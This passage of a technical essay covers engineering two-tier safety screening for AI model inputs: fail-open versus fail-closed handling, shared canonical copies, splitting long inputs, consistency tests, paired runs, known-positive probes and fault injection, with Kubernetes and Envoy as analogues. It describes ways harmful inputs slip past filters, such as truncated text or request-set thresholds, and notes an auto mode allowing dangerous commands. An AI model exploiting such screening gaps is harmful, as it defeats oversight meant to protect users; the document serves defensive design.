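A post-mortem can establish that a failure happened in a working system, and the order of events. It can also reveal undocumented connections, such as the one between a bot filter's file and the customer login page. It can't show how common a type of failure is, because failures that nobody notices don't get written up.

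Failing closed is easy to notice, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out. Cloudflare's automatic checks detected each outage within about three minutes, and millions of visitors would have noticed soon afterwards. ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet traffic, could confirm parts of the explanation from outside. It recorded error responses that lacked the usual components of Cloudflare's human-visitor check, as one would expect if the proxy had crashed. Failing open is harder to notice because the visitor still receives the page and the operator's error count doesn't rise.

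The effect on public records can be large. In an invented example, 100 filters fail closed and 100 fail open, and 90 of the first group but only five of the second lead to a published report. A reader would find 95 reports, 90 of them about failing closed, although the two kinds of failure were equally common. The reports would also exaggerate the harm of failing closed relative to failing open, because they would describe the harm from failing closed in detail and leave out most of the harm from failing open.

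Cloudflare's November report contains a small example of this imbalance. It describes the error pages at length, with a graph and a timeline, but covers the weaker spam detection in two sentences. There, Cloudflare writes that some checks on newly registered senders didn't run and that there was no critical effect on customers. The company says it later reviewed the messages its software had failed to move automatically. It gives no figure for how much spam got through, so readers can't compare the harm from the two failures.

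Companies also have less reason to publish a silent failure. They must explain an outage that their customers have already seen, but a report on unscreened inputs would reveal a problem nobody else knew about. It might also attract attackers if the gap were still open. The configuration issue that left GPT-5.5's final safeguards unverified is public because OpenAI chose to mention it.

The better evidence on silent failures comes from people who looked for them. Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling by reading the code of AI agents, and Langley found the browsers' behaviour by making the check fail on purpose. Both methods can find a failure before anyone is harmed, but neither measures the harm, since code that could let a harmful input through may never have received one.

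Attacks can be hard to identify in the logs after a filter has failed. Turner told Krebs on Security about a company whose log volume jumped during the November outage, when Cloudflare was no longer filtering its traffic. The company had the records and knew which hours to examine, but it was still trying to work out which requests had been real attacks. An operator whose filter failed open without an alert would first have to discover that it had failed.

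## Keeping both tiers on the same inputs

Most mismatches between tiers come from the ordinary software around the classifiers, so an operator can remove them without improving either classifier. Two widely used programs already contain many of the necessary parts. Kubernetes, which runs other programs across a cluster of computers, can send each change to the cluster to an outside service for approval. Envoy, which forwards web requests, can check each one with an outside service before letting it through. The developers of both programs have had to decide what happens when the outside service doesn't respond or receives the wrong version of a request, although neither program is an AI filter. Their documentation shows that engineers use these practices in real systems, but it doesn't measure how many harmful inputs the practices stop.

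### One copy for both tiers and the model

The first step is to build a canonical copy, a single standard version of the input. One program extracts the text from attachments, adds the earlier messages and puts everything in a fixed order, and both tiers receive the result. This prevents one tier from reading a contract while the other reads only its file name.

The model must receive the same copy of the input that both tiers screen. Otherwise, the tiers may screen a different text than the model receives. For example, if a program adds a web page to the prompt after screening, the model processes a page that neither tier has screened.

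Kubernetes avoids this by checking last. It first calls outside services known as "mutating" admission webhooks, which can alter a requested change, and then "validating" ones, which accept or reject the result. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* recommends a validating webhook for any policy that must apply to the final version. An older edition of Envoy's *External Authorization* recommends the opposite order, with the check first, so that no other filter handles an unauthorised request. The current edition warns that a later filter can then make Envoy choose the request's destination again, so the request may reach a destination that requires a check it never had. An AI system that changes prompts after an early check needs a second check just before the model.

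The same request can also arrive in several format versions. By default, Kubernetes converts it to a version the webhook has registered for. If the administrator chooses "Exact" matching instead, a request in an unregistered version skips the webhook.

An operator can verify that both tiers judged the same text by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes when the text changes, from the canonical copy. Each tier returns its verdict with the fingerprint and the number of tokens it examined. The program that combines the verdicts then rejects any verdict on a different or incomplete text. Kubernetes uses a simpler safeguard, requiring every webhook to copy the request's identifier into its reply. The identifier links the reply to the right request but doesn't show how much of the request the webhook examined.

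A shared copy can make extraction faults harder to notice. If the extraction program drops all the tables from a document, both tiers miss them, and their verdicts no longer differ in a way that might reveal the fault. The program should therefore mark an input as incomplete whenever it can't read all of it. Roughly comparing the document's length with the amount of extracted text also helps, since a 300-page PDF that yields 40 words probably consists of scanned images.

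### Long inputs

The simplest way to handle different size limits is to accept only what the smallest one allows. If the stricter tier takes 10,000 tokens and the looser one 100,000, the service rejects anything above 10,000 and tells the user why. This prevents long documents from getting only the looser check. The service has to count tokens separately for each tier, because two classifiers may split the same text into tokens differently.

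A gateway can have separate rules for oversized requests and outages. According to *ext auth server*, a settings reference from the gateway maker Solo.io, the gateway rejects a request over the size limit (4 KB by default) without starting the authorisation check, even if the operator has chosen to fail open. By contrast, a sample configuration from Envoy sends the outside service a partial copy of any request longer than 1,024 bytes. If the service approves such a request, its approval covers only the part it received.

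Raising the smallest cap is hard because every component on the route has its own limits. In a bug report, a user of Red Hat's OpenShift Service Mesh, which includes Envoy, said that after they raised the limit on how much of each request Envoy would pass to the check, Envoy rejected more requests as too large, including files well within the new limit. Once the limit reached 1,048,577 bytes, just over 1 MB, every request failed.

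The alternative is to split long inputs into overlapping pieces. With pieces of 10,000 tokens and an overlap of 1,000, a new piece starts every 9,000 tokens, so a 40,000-token contract makes five pieces. In general, if N is the length of the document, L the length of a piece and V the overlap:

number of pieces = (N − V) / (L − V), rounded up

Any passage of up to 1,000 tokens then appears whole in at least one piece. A 2,000-token passage has about a one-in-nine chance of being split so that no piece contains all of it.

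The system should flag the document if a tier flags any piece, and clear it only if the tier clears every piece. If a piece is missing and none of the others is flagged, the document has no verdict. Without this rule, the system could clear a document after four pieces passed and a fifth timed out.

Splitting misses harm that depends on distant parts of a document. The first page might define an innocent-sounding code word that the last page uses in a request, and neither page looks harmful alone. A larger overlap between pieces doesn't help unless it spans nearly the whole document. In this example, the looser tier can judge the entire contract, so the operator should have it judge both the whole contract and the pieces.

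False alarms also increase with the number of pieces. If a tier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it flags about 5% of harmless five-piece documents and 18% of twenty-piece ones. A higher threshold for each piece would reduce false alarms but also lower recall.

The case for splitting rests on this arithmetic. The closest measurement comes from the rolling-window probe for Gemini, which scored long prompts in short windows and missed few attacks. But the probe read the internal activations of a model that had processed the preceding text, whereas a classifier that receives a separate piece has no access to the rest.

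### A third value, and the most restrictive result

Each tier needs a way to report "no verdict" that no program can mistake for "clear". In Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)*, for example, the outside service can return an approval, a denial or an error, but only one at a time. Envoy counts errors separately and applies the operator's failure setting to them.

A Kubernetes webhook returns only true or false in the `allowed` field. Kubernetes can detect a failed call, but if the webhook catches its own error and returns true, Kubernetes receives an ordinary approval. The tier therefore has to produce the third value itself, because the failure happens there.

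Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, describes an industrial control system in which a language model proposes targets for a simulated distillation column. A gate simulates the next 30 minutes under each proposal and checks the result against nine safety limits. If the simulation fails, the gate blocks the proposal and logs the block under a separate category, so that an engineer can tell a broken simulation from a dangerous proposal.

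With three possible values, the program can combine the tiers by taking the most restrictive result:

```
if stricter is FLAG or looser is FLAG:
    stop(input)
else if stricter is CLEAR and looser is CLEAR:
    let_proceed(input)
else:
    apply_no_verdict_rule(input, cause)
```

Here, a "clear" from the looser tier can't cancel a flag from the stricter tier or replace a missing verdict. The rule may still let the input proceed on the looser verdict alone, but only if the operator has chosen to allow that for this hazard and cause.

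Settings need the same treatment as verdicts. If a project requires a threshold of 0.3 and a request specifies 0.7, the program should use 0.3. In Model Armor's precedence table, however, a request's template can replace the project's floor. Kubernetes similarly warns that users can skip webhooks that apply only to objects with certain labels, because users can set those labels themselves. A service for doctors may have good reason to use 0.7, but an administrator should grant a recorded exception instead of letting the request set the threshold.

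The most restrictive rule causes more false alarms. If each tier wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, together they flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The rule also doesn't suit commands that stop a machine, because wrongly blocking one is more dangerous than wrongly allowing it.

### The consistency test

When two tiers screen the same inputs for the same hazard, the stricter tier should flag every input that the looser tier flags. A violation is an input that the looser tier flags and the stricter tier clears. If the stricter tier has no verdict, the operator should count a skip instead, since there is no verdict to conflict with the looser tier's flag.

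When both tiers are one classifier at two thresholds, a single violation is strong evidence of a fault. A score above 0.7 is also above 0.3, so the tiers must have received different text, run different versions or used the wrong threshold. The main exception is numerical noise, because the same classifier can return slightly different scores on two runs. Rosenthal had a similar problem when his simulation started exactly on a safety limit and errors of about 0.00000001 counted as violations. He allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, left the limits unchanged and logged the exact margins. Operators can do the same, provided the tolerance is much smaller than the gap between the thresholds.

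The pattern of violations often suggests the cause:

| Where the violations occur | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only above a certain length | The stricter tier receives shortened text |
| Only in messages that refer to earlier ones | The stricter tier receives only the last message |
| Only in one customer's requests | A looser setting has replaced the stricter one |
| In all traffic after a certain date | Someone changed a model or threshold |
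| Only at scores close to a threshold | Numerical noise |

Passing the test proves little by itself, because a looser tier that flags nothing always passes, and a document that both tiers miss doesn't count as a violation.

### Paired runs on live traffic

Prepared test examples won't include every unusual file that users send, so the operator should also compare the tiers on live traffic. A parallel system already has verdicts from both tiers on most inputs. In a cascade or fallback design, the operator can run the tier that was skipped after the user has received a reply, so the comparison adds no delay.

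Every violation involves a flag from the looser tier, so the most efficient way to find violations is to run the stricter tier on everything the looser one flags. If the looser tier flags 4,000 of a million requests, that takes at most 4,000 extra checks. A random sample of 10,000 requests would take more checks and contain only about 40 of those flags. If people review it, a random sample can still help estimate how much harm both tiers miss.

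The first comparison should use the text that each tier received in production. If there is a violation, the operator can run both tiers again on the canonical copy. If the violation disappears, the tiers had received different inputs. If it remains, the cause is in the classifiers or their settings.

Kubernetes' developers used paired runs when replacing handwritten validation code with a new set of declared rules. For a time, the software checked objects with both and counted how often the results differed, with a separate counter for crashes in the new validator. The design proposal *KEP-5468* treats any mismatch as a sign of a bug and describes how to watch such counters across an entire test run instead of within one test. Kubernetes (2026) announced that the new method had become generally available in version 1.36, replacing thousands of lines of handwritten code.

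That is a good precedent for two programs that should give identical answers, but two AI models may legitimately disagree. The stricter tier isn't always right. A list of forbidden phrases might flag "how do I kill a frozen process?", while a language model correctly clears it as a question about computers. But auto mode allowed six dangerous commands that human testers in Anthropic's study refused.

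When the two tiers use different models, people have to judge a sample of the disagreements, and the operator should track how often they occur. If the stricter tier normally clears 4% of what the looser one flags and that figure rises to 12% after an update, someone should investigate, even if each case looks defensible. Setting the alert level takes engineering judgment.

### A day's count

The operator should also count how many requests each tier judged. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a day. The stricter tier judges 988,000 and the looser one 999,500, and 400 requests get no verdict from either. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

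| | Looser tier judged | Looser tier had no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier judged | 987,900 | 100 | 988,000 |
| Stricter tier had no verdict | 11,600 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Total | 999,500 | 500 | 1,000,000 |

A dashboard that shows "screened by at least one tier" will read 99.96%. That figure is correct, but it counts the 11,600 requests that had only the looser check as fully screened. An operator who relies on the stricter tier needs to see that tier's coverage, which is 98.8%.

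The effect on recall depends on how many of those 11,600 requests are harmful, which depends on who sent them. If 2% are harmful, that is 232 requests. The looser tier, with a recall of 0.70, flags about 162 of them, while the stricter tier would have flagged about 220. About 58 more harmful requests therefore get through that day, which lowers effective recall. If only 0.1% are harmful, about three more get through.

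If the tiers failed independently, only about six requests in a million would go unjudged by both (1.2% of 0.05% of a million). The much larger number, 400, suggests a shared cause, such as a file type that neither tier accepts or a fault in the program that builds the canonical copy.

The operator can't work this out from separate totals for each tier. If the only figures are 988,000 and 999,500, the number of requests that neither tier judged could be anything from 0 to 500. The operator has to record both verdicts under one request identifier and count the combinations.

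An alert on the skip rate should cover each tier, cause and type of input separately. Suppose PDFs make up 0.2% of traffic and the stricter tier stops reading them. Its skip rate on PDFs jumps to 100%, but its overall skip rate rises only from 1.2% to about 1.4%, an increase that heavy traffic could also cause. A skip rate that falls to exactly zero should also trigger an alert, because a program may have started to record skips as clears.

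### Known-positive inputs

Antivirus engineers have long used a harmless file to test whether a scanner is working. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* describes a string of 68 ordinary characters that most antivirus products, by agreement, treat as a virus. EICAR, a European antivirus research institute, developed it with another research group, CARO, so that customers could test their software without real viruses. EICAR also offers the file in a zip archive, and in an archive nested inside another. If a scanner catches the plain file but misses an archived one, the engine works but doesn't scan inside the archive.

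*Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018), from the industry testing-standards group AMTSO, lists among the test file's purposes checking whether a scanner is installed correctly and what happens when it finds a virus. A correctly installed scanner can still miss the file, and Abrams (1999) gives possible reasons, including that the string isn't at the very start of the file or that the scanner doesn't support the test. The security company Webroot compares the file to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't show how well the detector senses smoke.

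A screening operator can follow this model by using a few mild prompts that both tiers reliably flag. The operator should test them in separate versions, with a prompt at the beginning, middle or end of a long document, in a PDF, or in an earlier message of a conversation. Each version tests a different part of the route to the classifier. The test should also include harmless inputs, since a tier that flags everything would pass a test made only of prompts that should be flagged.

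Rotating several differently worded prompts is better than agreeing on one fixed marker, because a program could recognise a marker by simple text matching even while the classifier behind it was down. The prompts shouldn't count towards the service's ordinary flag rate.

### Breaking the system on purpose

Known positives test the system while it works. Fault injection tests what happens when it doesn't, by making a component fail deliberately in a test environment, as Langley did with browsers' revocation checks. For a screening layer, the operator can inject each cause of a missing verdict:

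| Injected fault | What the operator should see |
|---|---|
| The stricter tier waits longer than its time limit | "No verdict", with timeout as the cause |
| The classifier returns "not a number" | "No verdict", not "clear" |
| An input is one token over the cap | A clear rejection, or a complete set of pieces |
| One piece of a split document fails | "No verdict" on the document, unless another piece is flagged |
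| Both tiers fail | The no-verdict rule, and an alert |
| An engineer switches off one rule | Normal service, with a record of the skipped rule |

The last test would have triggered the kind of fault that caused Cloudflare's December outage. The operator has to check both the outcome and the log, because the system may correctly stop an input but log it as an ordinary flag, which would distort the next day's count.

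Fault tests should use only synthetic inputs. If an engineer disables a tier on live traffic to see whether the system fails open, and it does, harmful requests from real users may get through. The browser test is direct evidence that fault injection can reveal hidden behaviour. Engineers have to judge how often to repeat fault injection and how many combinations to try, based on the resources it takes.

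### Failure settings in Kubernetes and Envoy

A named setting is easier to review than a decision in error-handling code. In Kubernetes, `failurePolicy` can be `Fail`, the default, which rejects the request when a webhook doesn't answer, or `Ignore`, which lets it continue. Envoy's equivalent, `failure_mode_allow`, defaults to false in the copy of its interface definition on pkg.go.dev, so Envoy also fails closed unless the operator changes it. The time limit is in effect part of the failure setting. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds by default. Envoy waits 200 milliseconds, and many language models would take longer than that.

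An add-on can install a value different from Kubernetes' own default, so administrators can't rely on knowing the default. For example, KEDA 2.13, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program run, sets its webhooks to `Ignore` (*Admission Webhooks*). Kubernetes (2022) therefore recommends reviewing the configuration regularly, by hand or with an automatic scanner.

Engineers disagree about which value to choose. In *Fail Open Mitigation*, the software company Styra advises letting webhooks that cover all resources fail open and monitoring for anything admitted during a failure. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise based on a real outage, shows the risk of failing closed, since a broken webhook blocked every change to the cluster, including those needed to restart the webhook. Kubernetes suggests making critical controls fail closed and allowing less critical ones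 to fail open.

Styra's advice only partly applies to AI screening, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has read it. An object that breaks the rules usually stays in the cluster, so an administrator can still find and remove it later.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* suggests reducing the conflict by letting mutating webhooks fail open, then using a validating webhook to check the result against policy. An object that already complies still gets through when the mutating webhook is down. A screening system could likewise let an optional step, such as removing names from a prompt, fail open, as long as a later tier checks for names. Kubernetes also advises administrators to exclude the webhook's own part of the cluster from its checks, so that a broken webhook can restart.

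Both programs count results by category. Envoy has separate counters for requests that the outside service approved, requests it denied, errors, errors that Envoy let through, and requests for which the administrator had disabled the check. The last counter covers requests that went unchecked even though nothing failed. Kubernetes counts webhook calls that failed open, and labels each rejection to show whether a policy or a failed call caused it. Kubernetes 1.34 classifies the fail-open counter as "alpha", which means that a later version may remove it, so an alert built on it should also sound if the counter disappears.

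### Checks before each release

A change to either tier, the gateway, the extraction program or the main model can break the match between the two tiers, so the operator should repeat the measurements before releasing it. For example, Kubernetes developers removed an old format for one type of object in version 1.16. According to Kubernetes, a webhook registered only for the old format then stopped receiving objects sent in the new one, although neither the webhook nor its configuration had changed.

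Promptfoo advises Model Armor customers to rerun the same labelled examples after every template change and to record the template's version with each result. Its tool can also run a strict and a moderate template on the same prompts, which makes the consistency test easy to add.

Totals aren't enough for these comparisons. Suppose the old version of the stricter tier flags 380 of 400 harmful examples and the new one flags 376. Recall has fallen by only one percentage point, but the new version may have missed twelve examples that the old one flagged, while catching eight others. If all twelve are long PDFs, the release has probably introduced a fault.

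Fallback should be off during these tests, or the results may mix two tiers. Rosenthal allowed no fallback model or provider in his experiments, so every recorded result came from the configuration named beside it. After these tests, the operator can switch fallback on and measure the whole system separately.

Kubernetes also recommends testing webhooks in a staging cluster that closely resembles the production one. For a new mutating webhook, it recommends starting with `Ignore` in a single test area and expanding gradually. An operator who does the same for a new screening tier needs a reminder to change the setting afterwards, because a temporary fail-open rule can easily become permanent. Checks on classifiers hosted by another company should also run on a schedule, since the company may change a model without telling its customers.

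### What these practices cost

Running both tiers at once needn't add their delays. Kubernetes, for example, calls validating webhooks in parallel and mutating ones in sequence. If the stricter tier takes 600 milliseconds and the looser one 100, a parallel system has both verdicts after 600 milliseconds instead of 700. It still has to wait for the slower tier before it can clear an input.

The compute required is a stronger objection. Suppose the looser check uses 1 unit of compute per input and the stricter check uses 10. Running both on every input takes 11 units per input. A cascade that sends 5% of inputs to the stricter tier averages 1.5 units, about a seventh as much. Few operators will give up that saving for a hazard of moderate severity. They can keep the cascade, set its first stage to over-flag, and run the stricter tier on a random 1% of the inputs that the first stage clears.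 This sampling adds about 0.1 units per input and reveals some of what the first stage misses.

Splitting uses quota as well as computing time. The five pieces of the 40,000-token contract total 44,000 tokens, only 10% more than the original, but they need five calls instead of one. Model Armor's default quota on Google Cloud is 1,200 calls a minute per project, though customers can ask Google to adjust it. A service with a million requests a day averages about 694 a minute. If it checks both the prompt and the reply, it needs about 1,389 calls a minute even without splitting. If an operator adds calls without raising the quota, more checks will return no verdict.

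Paired runs also raise a privacy problem, because the inputs most worth keeping for review are often the most sensitive. Most of the counts need only the verdicts, the length, the cause of any skip and the fingerprint. A screening operator could therefore keep the full text only for disagreements, delete it after a few days and limit who can read it. According to Kubernetes, its audit log offers a similar choice of detail. A lower level records whether a webhook altered an object, and a higher level also records the alteration. Even a fingerprint isn't fully anonymous, since someone with the log can compute fingerprints of likely short messages and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this unless that person also has the key.

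### Different methods, same inputs

A second tier can add little if it is too similar to the first. In the earlier example, tiers with independent errors together caught more harmful inputs than nested tiers did. An engineer might therefore want the tiers to differ as much as possible, which the consistency test seems to discourage.

The tiers can still differ in method while receiving the same inputs. One might be a list of phrases and the other a language model, or two companies might train them on different examples. Their errors can then differ because they process the text differently. Giving one tier only the first quarter of a document also changes its errors, but only by adding misses. When tiers differ in method, an operator should expect some violations of the consistency test and review them instead of treating each one as a bug.

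It is sometimes sensible to check only part of a conversation. Kong, for example, checks only the latest message by default. A tier can receive the whole conversation and still focus on the last message, as long as it reports which part it examined. The operator then knows that the earlier messages depend on another check.

The objection is stronger against the shared extraction program, because a mistake there affects every tier. The operator can run a second extraction program on a small sample of files and compare the two texts. This can show, for example, that one program dropped a table, which comparing the tiers' verdicts would not reveal.
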